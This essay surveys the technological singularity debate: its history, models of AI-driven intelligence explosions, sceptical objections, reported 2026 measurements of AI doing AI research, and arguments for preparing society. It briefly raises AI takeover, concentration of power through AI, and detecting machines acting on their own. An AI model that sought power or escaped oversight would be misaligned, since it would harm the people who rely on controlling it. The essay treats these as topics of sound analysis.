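# Whether to Plan for the Technological Singularity: Its Expected Social Effects and the Sceptical Case

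## What the singularity means and how it became a political question

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which accelerating technology changes human affairs beyond recognition. Most writers expect it to come through superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Many of them expect superintelligence to come through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, so that years of AI progress take months or less.

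The political dispute is about whether societies should prepare now for the effects of a singularity that may never happen. Some scholars say they should, because the change could be too fast to manage once it starts. Sceptics reply that the scenario is speculative, that institutions absorb new technology slowly however fast research advances, and that planning for a singularity draws attention away from harms AI already causes. A third group studies how the expectation of a singularity can influence spending and policy, whether or not one occurs.

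### From von Neumann to Vinge

The term goes back to *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary of his friend, a mathematician who helped to build early computers and the hydrogen bomb. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs as people knew them "could not continue". The wording is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though later writers, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, quote it as von Neumann's own. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) objects that "essential singularity", a term from complex analysis, overdramatises what was only a forecast of unprecedented rapid change. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one, since many proponents argue only for exponential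 growth. An exponential curve gets very steep but does not reach infinity at any date.

Von Neumann's own fears were political. *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) argued that the industrial revolution had been safe as long as it had room to spread. Because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales, faster machines had mostly enlarged the units that technology affected, such as armies, markets and states, rather than leading people to do the same things in less time. By 1955 those units were about as large as the earth, and nuclear weapons could decide a war before anyone devised a defence. Von Neumann wrote that even smaller technological changes than those he expected "profoundly transform political and social relationships". He wanted governments to deal with the immediate dangers first, but also to think about the form those dangers would take decades later.

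Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this passage near the start of a timeline of such ideas. The statistician I. J. Good then supplied the mechanism that most people now associate with the singularity. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he wrote that a machine good enough at design could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would no longer need to work. His better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more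 probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

Good had imagined much of this three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a lizard, then building one equal to a human baby and, for a little more money, one equal to a baby Newton. Engineers would teach this last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger, cheaper one. Medicine would then make major advances every month. The end of disease would cause overpopulation and cheap robots would cause unemployment, so the machines would have to propose political and economic remedies. Good wanted a single machine under United Nations control, because rival machines might come into conflict. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

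Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave the idea its present name and much of its pessimism. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he told a NASA symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Before it arrived, he expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs until only a small elite did truly productive work. Afterwards the human era would end, possibly in ways worse than physical extinction. Vinge argued that laws could not prevent this, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. People would still set the initial conditions, but he admitted that they might not know which choices were right.

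Predictions of when the singularity will arrive have a poor record. Good's predictions of 1978 and, more broadly, the twentieth century both failed. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating in 1909 from trends such as the doubling of coal output, expected progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025, which also did not happen. These failures are a reason to distrust forecasts of timing, but they weaken Good's three steps less because those steps contain no date.

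### What the careful accounts have in common

There were so many versions of the singularity that critics had reason to doubt they all described the same thing. Amnon Eden had organised two conference tracks on the subject and co-edited a volume of essays in which critics answered each author. His report for policymakers, *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), defends the debate as legitimate and concludes that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity.

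Superintelligence in these accounts means minds so far beyond the human range that an IQ score no longer measures anything useful. Acceleration is growth at a rising rate, though authors disagree about what is growing: intelligence for Good, computations per second per dollar for Kurzweil, and economic output for the economist Robin Hanson. Discontinuity is a turning point past which nobody can foresee events. Eden traces the metaphor to black holes, whose event horizon hides what lies behind it. Ulam's phrase more likely came from mathematics, since "essential singularity" is a standard term there and he and von Neumann were both mathematicians, but the black hole fits the way later writers use the word.

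Discontinuity matters most for planning, because if nobody can see past the turning point, people can prepare only for the period leading up to it. Eden's definition also allows the turning point to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades. Only the longer end of that range leaves time for elections, new laws and retraining, so two people who both expect a singularity in Eden's sense could need quite different policies.

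The definition fits the modern literature better than it fits the origin of the term. Ulam's sentence mentions acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence, and Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden discusses, also accepts only part of the definition. He measures the evolution of galaxies, living things and machines by the energy that flows through them relative to their mass. He accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but sees no reason to rank its arrival above earlier steps in the growth of complexity. He may well be right on a cosmic scale, but this view is of limited help to a legislature.

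Eden distinguishes a singularity in which machines become superintelligent from one in which people do, by merging with technology. Kurzweil expects the second kind in the 2040s. Writers usually present the machine version as a threat and the human version as salvation, and Eden blames much of the public confusion on mixing the two. Superintelligent machines raise the political questions of who controls them and what everyone else lives on. With enhancement, the question is who gets it, and one of Vinge's reviewers warned him that it would create "a rather sinister elite". The recent argument about planning is mostly about machines.

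### From programmed goals to the division of income

The singularity was already a political question by 1962, when Good wrote of putting the United Nations in charge. In the next item in the same book, Oliver Selfridge proposed paying the unemployed so well that people would give up half their pay to have a job. Political discussion faded around 2000, when a small Californian group, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, set out to build "friendly" AI. Discussion then centred on whether the first superintelligence would be friendly or hostile, which depended on the goals its programmers gave it. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, complains that researchers had come to treat the singularity as "a technical rather than a political challenge".

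James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist, had made a similar complaint to the institute's own audience. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (2007), he agreed with his hosts at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that human-level AI was likely and dangerous, but not that "three guys in their shorts" in a laboratory would solve the world's problems. He expected machines to displace most human occupations by the middle of the century, and said that industrial countries would therefore have to renegotiate the relationship between education, work, income and retirement. At present, schooling leads to a job that pays for both daily life and old age, an arrangement that fails if machines do the job. Hughes wanted a "general social wage" paid out of what robots produce, so that the gains would not go only to the owners of capital and a shrinking group of workers.

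He also wanted the more dangerous AI capacities to be licensed, as driving is, and the most dangerous to be under democratic government control, as bombs are. He cited existing arrangements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which some 40 countries restrict trade in goods with military uses, including supercomputers. He also cited the Human Genome Project, which spent one dollar in twenty on research into the ethics, law and social effects of genetics.

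Hughes's evidence on jobs was weak. He cited forecasts of 50% unemployment by 2050 and 60% by 2030, and called the second one far too optimistic. Economists expect markets to create new kinds of work, but he replied that he could think of very few jobs people would keep, such as sex work, psychiatry and poetry. Failing to imagine new jobs does little to show that none will appear. But his proposal does not depend on a singularity. He meant it to apply whether the machines had wills of their own or were "zombies", and ordinary automation would raise the same question about income if it were widespread enough.

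Pueyo starts from the opposite end and supposes that the engineers succeed. In his thought experiment AI systems reliably pursue the goals people give them, and they emerge in an economy under neoliberal policy, in which governments mainly create and support markets and otherwise keep out of the way. Firms that hold on to more of their earnings grow faster and crowd out the rest. For the economy as a whole, the sum is roughly:

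retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

Competition then pushes wages down to what workers need to stay alive and keep working, or to zero if machines are cheaper. It also shrinks payments to owners, because a firm that pays households no dividends outgrows a firm that does. Owners may object that they earn these payments by deciding where capital goes, but automated systems already determined between half and two thirds of US stock trading when Pueyo wrote. Eventually most demand comes from firms investing and serves no human purpose, even though no machine has disobeyed anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that total output would be so vast that even a minute share would be a fortune. Pueyo answers that food and other essentials may stay scarce, in which case their prices would rise and a minute share would buy very little.

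Much of the bleakness comes from Pueyo's assumptions. He assumes no political limits on markets, and a state that taxed retained earnings heavily would immediately change the outcome. He replies that global competition makes such rules hard to keep, and that people living off these firms would be parasites, which in nature have high death rates. The analogy is poor because law decides who owns a firm. His narrower point, that solving the technical problem would leave open who benefits, holds up better. A reader can accept that point while rejecting his remedy of degrowth, a deliberately smaller economy built on redistribution and sharing.

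In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Less than two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the experts' warnings as he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini think such responses skip a stage, because people argue about whether AI will save or ruin society before settling whether it will transform society at all. They hold that this earlier question depends on beliefs about history at least as much as on technical knowledge.

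### Three separate claims

Advocates of planning usually conflate three claims: that an intelligence explosion will happen, that it would transform society, and that planning now would help. A sceptic may reject any one of them and accept the others.

The claim that there will be an intelligence explosion concerns AI systems and the research that produces them. Muehlhauser (2012) defends a modest version, which requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans and implies nothing about jobs or governments. Someone can doubt this claim and still expect upheaval. Brian Tomasik predicts in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that AI will transform the world this century through a gradual "soft takeoff", in which many sectors adjust together, though he does not rule out a sudden one.

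Whether an intelligence explosion would transform society depends heavily on diffusion, the spread of a technology across firms, institutions and households. A machine might design a drug in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, approve it, manufacture it and pay for it. So a sceptic can accept that an explosion could happen inside laboratories and still expect fairly ordinary change outside them. Von Neumann's remark about human reaction times lends some support to this view. Even Vinge thought that without superhuman minds the world would get a glut of technical riches "never properly absorbed".

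People who accept both of those claims can still reject planning because they think it is too early or would not work. The *Superintelligence FAQ* gives an example of the first reason: if superintelligence came only in 2190, people in 2070 would have far more resources for planning than anyone has today. Vinge's doubts about bans and well-aimed pushes are an example of the second.

People who reject the claim that it is too early to plan usually cite the risk of lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as a distribution of power, becomes very hard to reverse. Pueyo suggests that a point of no return could come well before superintelligence, once computerised markets run so much of life that governments cannot regain control of decisions. If so, a society that waits for better evidence may lose the ability to choose.

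Planning also competes for officials' time with work on the harms and benefits of AI systems already in use, such as job changes, surveillance, fraud and discrimination, unless the same measure serves both. Hughes proposed one that might do both. He wanted governments and security firms to extend the networks that already tracked computer viruses, so that they could also detect a machine intelligence acting on its own. In the week of his talk, the Storm Worm, a network of hijacked computers, had spread to as many as two million machines and was attacking researchers who tried to examine it.

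## Whether automated AI research would set off an explosion

Good argued that a machine able to design machines would design better ones, but the improvements could still come slowly, because each one may be harder to find than the last. An explosion would happen only if the supply of research labour grew faster than the difficulty of the research. Forecasters have tried to use the history of computing to estimate whether this would happen, and during 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI systems do.

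### Three feedback loops

Suppose a company trains an AI system that can do everything its research staff do. Training a model takes far more computation than running a copy of it, so the chips that trained the system can afterwards run many copies at once. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands for the leading models of the time, and would reach many millions within a few years. The copies look for better training methods, better data and more efficient ways of running models. The improvements they find let the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, in the next round of research.

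The start could be less dramatic than one would expect from the number of copies. If the first such system needed thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect the thinking time required to fall soon afterwards, as AI systems become more efficient.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls this the software loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and two colleagues, also describes two slower loops. In the chip technology loop, AI systems take over research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML and design better chips, which run better AI. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build the factories and make more chips. The table gives the paper's rough guesses for each loop on its own.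 "Effective computing power" counts an improvement in software as if it were extra chips.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
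| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth |

The software loop will probably come first, because the work is entirely virtual and the companies that would automate it already hold the data. Adding other loops makes acceleration more likely. Forethought puts the chance at about 75% once AI systems do both software and chip research, and about 90% once robots also make the chips. These estimates don't account for regulation or conflict. But they mean that a sceptic who shows that the software loop would slow down has ruled out only the most sudden kind of explosion, since a slower one could still start in the chip factories.

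### When the doublings speed up

Eth and Davidson reduce the software question to one number, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the cumulative research input doubles. To double efficiency once, researchers have to multiply all the research ever done by 2^(1/r), which means that each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it. If AI systems do the research, and their speed is proportional to software efficiency, they also work twice as fast as they did one doubling earlier. So:

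length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The following example assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Each doubling, relative to the last | First five doublings, in months | Total for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2, 3.0 | 34 months |
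| 1 | 1.00 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 12, 16.2, 21.7, 29.3, 39.4 | 119 months |

At r = 2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the total time approaches a limit of about 41 months. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take just under 40 months, and the next ten take a little over five weeks. Real growth can't become infinite, so the limit is only the date by which the model must have stopped describing events.

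At r = 0.7 progress slows down, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle, but it can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, AI software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months. They compare that very loosely with a year of combined software and hardware progress in 2025, but the systems being improved would already be able to replace AI researchers.

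Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. The research group Epoch AI compared gains in efficiency with the growing number of researchers in several fields. For computer vision, its central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It found about 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Because these figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run, Eth and Davidson raise them and arrive at a range of 1 to 4. They then lower that range to between 0.5 and 2 if the number of chips stays fixed. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adopts their estimate.

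That range is too wide to settle the question. At 0.4, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last, and the feedback loop would stall at once. At the central value of 1.2, the limit is more than nine years away if the first doubling takes 12 months, but only nine months away if it takes one month. Most of the argument is about r, but for planning, the speed of research at the moment of full automation matters about as much.

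### Fixed chips and slow training runs

The most serious omission in the simple model is computing power. The historical estimates come from years in which researchers had more chips every year, and this growth may explain much of the improvement in algorithms. More chips allow more and larger experiments, as well as training at new scales where nobody has yet looked for the easy improvements. A pure software explosion would have neither advantage, because the supply of chips would not grow.

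Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted certain properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Some methods, such as better prompting, need few large experiments. Eth and Davidson admit that it is an open question whether all this would be enough.

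Training time is another obstacle, since a new leading model can take months to train. They suggest splitting efficiency gains between larger models and shorter training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could make the model ten times as large and still finish in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

The philosopher Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the length of a round has a larger effect than earlier modellers had noticed. The equations behind the 41-month limit treat improvement as continuous, as if every discovery sped up research the moment someone made it. In practice a discovery has to go into a new system before it helps, and that takes time. If a round can never take less than, say, a week, then only a finite number of rounds fit before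 any given date, each with a finite gain, and the curve never becomes vertical. For it to do so, the rounds would have to shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year would manage this, but rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ would not. (Ord also writes r, but for the exponent in the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is AI capability. In the simple model his exponent equals 2 minus 1 divided by Forethought's r, so both pass 1 together.)

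Ord's result removes the singularity in the strict mathematical sense but leaves much of the practical worry. Growth with rounds of constant length can still be faster than any exponential, because each round may bring a far larger jump than the one before. A government facing a much larger jump every three months would still have reason to worry, even if growth never became infinite at a finite date.

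Help from outside the software loop might also overcome some of its obstacles. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads across tasks fast enough, but sceptics doubt that it will.

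### Thorstad's objections

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by David Thorstad, is the fullest philosophical case against an explosion. Thorstad challenges the assumption that self-improving AI would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate, for long enough to surpass people by orders of magnitude. He uses five premises to argue that nobody has given good enough reasons to believe this, though he does not try to prove it impossible.

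He first argues that sustained acceleration of this kind would be extraordinary, so anyone who predicts it needs correspondingly strong evidence. Eth and Davidson can reply that they assume no sudden jumps, only continued improvement in software, whose efficiency they estimate has been doubling about every six months. This makes the claim less extraordinary, but their evidence is still not strong enough, because their estimates of r extend well below 1.

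Thorstad's next premise is that good ideas get harder to find. The standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad is right that returns diminish, but r already allows for that. Even at r = 2, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much research as the last. Chips are an encouraging case for believers in an explosion. Chip density doubled about twenty times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, which suggests an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for AI chips, though they suspect both are somewhat high.

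The premise about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Speeding up one part of a process achieves little once another part limits the overall speed, and in AI research the slow part could be experiments, training runs or some kind of judgement that AI systems lack. The workarounds already described are plausible replies, but nobody knows how well they would work with a fixed number of chips and a workforce a thousand times larger.

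Thorstad also points to physical limits on chips and energy. Forethought accepts that growth must stop somewhere and asks how far away the limit is. Its figure of 10¹² for software is the product of two estimates. It supposes that training the first AI system at the level of top human experts will take about 10²⁹ operations, while a human learns with about 10²⁴, so matching the human brain would make software 10⁵ times as efficient. It then guesses that software could become 10⁷ times as efficient as the brain. The second estimate is close to pure speculation, so the total deserves little weight. Still, the human brain is unlikely to be the best possible design, and a limit well above it would allow a large explosion before growth slowed.

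The last premise is that intelligence grows more slowly than the things that produce it. For example, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly steady gains in chess ratings, so even an exponential rise in efficiency might bring only a steady rise in intelligence. Ord's paper makes a point for another purpose that is also a good reply to this premise. A chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of beating an opponent, so the same history of computer chess is linear in ratings and exponential in odds. Thorstad's premise therefore depends on which scale one picks. The opposite claim, that intelligence would accelerate, has the same problem, because there is no agreed scale of general intelligence on which to show it.

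Thorstad then examines the two best-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis. David Chalmers relied on the idea that a more intelligent designer produces a proportionately more intelligent successor. Bostrom treated the speed of improvement as the effort applied to a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement, and suggested that the resistance might be low. Thorstad thinks neither gives much evidence for the growth that the argument requires, which seems a fair criticism. The work on r is meant to supply that evidence, and so far it has produced roughly even odds for the software loop, which justify taking the possibility seriously but not predicting it with confidence.

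### What companies and testers measured in 2026

Until recently the debate had to rely on history and analogy. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released data from its own laboratories. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents, and the division of computing power. Anthropic measured the share of research on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (close collaboration) or above, and none was at AL5.

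OpenAI's figures are less precise. GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a report by OpenAI that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days.

A company can hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and go no faster if its researchers still wait for the same experiments. The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's overall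 judgement that progress is about twice as fast (possibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by acknowledging that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers the situation grim, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would still be consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released. METR also investigated only Anthropic, as The Indian Express points out, so other companies may be moving at a different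 pace.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's models improved only about twice as fast. This gap fits the premise about bottlenecks, since staff may have finished their own tasks much faster and then had to wait for something else. But they may also have overestimated their productivity, as people tend to. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but its analysis of them is redacted.

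A twofold speed-up is also weak evidence about r. Adding a large new workforce makes research faster whatever the returns are, and in Forethought's model a loop with r below 1 would start with the same burst as one with r above 1. Anthropic has not reached the stage where the two cases differ, when AI does nearly all the work and progress either keeps accelerating or slows down again.

METR also tracks time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for software tasks rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

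Lee pointed out that the 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The apparent acceleration in those months could therefore have been a statistical artefact. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objected that the tasks were unrealistic, since a computer had to be able to score them, and that METR had timed a small and biased sample of people. A bad sample would distort the number of hours more than the doubling time, unless the error grew with the length of the task. The objection about realism matters more to the question of an explosion, because a computer cannot easily score choices about what to research.

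### Why the evidence does not settle it

People close to this work disagree as well. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of these measurements were made. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, whether companies would release such systems, and what the risks and remedies were.

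Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, from AI that codes well to AI that does research on its own. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 transcripts contained technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about computing power (11 interviews). Fifteen participants distinguished running experiments from the harder job of having good ideas. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, though the paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25.

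Employees of the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain the disagreement, company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics said the companies had investors to impress, and one PhD student said anyone who raised the subject at a university risked looking like a crackpot. The sample cannot show how common these views are. The interviewers invited 182 people, found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. They also defined automation loosely, as AI that contributes meaningfully to the development of leading models, so some of the agreement may be about a much milder change than Forethought's scenario.

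In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, held a workshop for researchers, forecasters and officials on why informed people disagree. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of research in mind. Some imagined AI multiplying research productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold, with each gain helping to produce the next. Others imagined the same early gains petering out. In the picture named after Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, a few tasks that AI cannot do hold back all the others. In the "expanding pie", progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so research may become very fast while people remain central to it.

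People who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress can both explain evidence that seems to count against their view. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress took it as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, those who expect fast progress see momentum. The others reply that the easy tasks go first, and that getting through them quickly means progress will stall sooner on the hard ones.

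Toner and her co-authors therefore doubt that data will settle the dispute in advance, but they list indicators worth collecting anyway. Some measure general abilities, such as finishing long tasks, handling "messy" tasks that lack a clear goal, and learning on the job. Others are benchmarks for four levels of research work, rising from engineering to experiments, ideas, and the direction of whole research programmes. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and warn that good results there may appear only shortly before full automation. A third group consists of data from inside companies, including the size of the tasks that staff delegate, the pace of progress, and the gap between internal and public models.

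Anthropic's 26% and METR's estimate of speed are indicators of this last kind, and later readings of both could show which of the four pictures is right. If the AI-led share approached 100%, accelerating progress would look like an explosion, and slowing progress would mean a fizzle. If the share stalled, Amdahl's law would be the better guide if progress also stopped accelerating, while continued acceleration would fit the expanding pie. However, an explosion and a fizzle can be distinguished only after people have handed over nearly all the work.

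Workshop participants also disagreed about how much would change outside the companies if AI research did become fully automated. Some found it obvious that a system able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought it would need large amounts of new data for each field, or long sequences of physical experiments in which each result decides the next test. If they are right, automating the laboratories would affect everyone else only after a delay, which governments could use to respond.

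## What an explosion would do to society and which preparations could not wait

If AI systems could do all of AI research, companies could also set them to work on medicine, weapons and manufacturing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Moorhouse make the fullest case that societies should prepare for the results now. They argue that AI would multiply the world's research labour and so produce a century of technological progress in about ten years, but that human decisions would not speed up to match, and that some of them would be almost impossible to reverse.

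MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a world with perfectly obedient AI could still go badly, because cheap new weapons could spread or a few people could use the AI to take power. They are responding partly to others who expect superintelligence, many of whom think that everything depends on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### A century of technology in ten years

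The number of human researchers grows by less than 5% a year. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the total amount of thinking that AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year. Each year, better software let the same chips run about ten times as many copies of a model, and companies had about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them. This growth hardly affects total research while AI does only a little of it. Once AI systems contributed as much as all human researchers together, total research would grow almost as fast as AI's contribution.

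This part of the argument does not depend on the software feedback loop. In the paper's conservative scenario, the loop fails and training runs stop getting larger, but once AI research effort matches the human total, it still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

To find out how much research a century of progress would take, they use a standard model from growth economics:

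growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers working in parallel sometimes duplicate one another's efforts, and β at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For technology to advance ten times as fast from the first day, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold (10 to the power 1/0.75). To sustain that pace, it then has to grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold, and the conservative scenario provides more than 15,000 times that.

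The obvious weakness is that research also needs laboratories, materials and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly while particle physics and drug trials lagged. With so much thinking available, researchers could also plan each experiment far more carefully and learn more from it. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical limits by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a wide margin.

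In a footnote, they give a less favourable version of the argument, which they credit to Phil Trammell. Suppose that progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because researchers eventually all have to wait for the same experiments. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then raise productivity growth from 1.5% a year to about 20%, compared with the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up. They concede that the case is then no longer clear, especially if ideas also get harder to find. Whether a century of progress could happen in a decade therefore depends more on how far thought can replace experiment than on the number of AI researchers. The estimate of that number could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing much.

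They expect factories to speed up as well. A robot that costs $100,000 and can do a $50,000-a-year job could work about five times as many hours as a person, so its work would be worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 in annual running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months, and the owner could buy more robots with the proceeds. But this calculation uses today's wages, which would fall if robots multiplied that quickly.

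MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress to more than double average incomes, but they add that the benefits might take longer than the decade to spread through the economy. Some political effects could come sooner, since a new weapon can change the balance of power when only one army has it.

### Decisions that do not speed up

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a pace by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. Thirty new states write constitutions within a year as the European empires break up.

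If history had run ten times faster from 1925, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have begun in late 1928 and lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

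If people sped up along with everything else, the same history would happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise this, so they offer a second version in which technology arrives at the compressed pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The second version is the better guide because faster research would not have shortened the Cuban missile crisis, which took 13 days partly because ships had to cross an ocean and governments had to exchange letters. More likely, crises of ordinary length would come ten times as often and overlap, and the same few officials would have to deal with all of them. Some inventions do leave less time for a decision, as von Neumann feared nuclear weapons would. Governments could prepare for overlapping crises by training more people, but for weapons that leave no time to think, they would need agreements not to deploy them.

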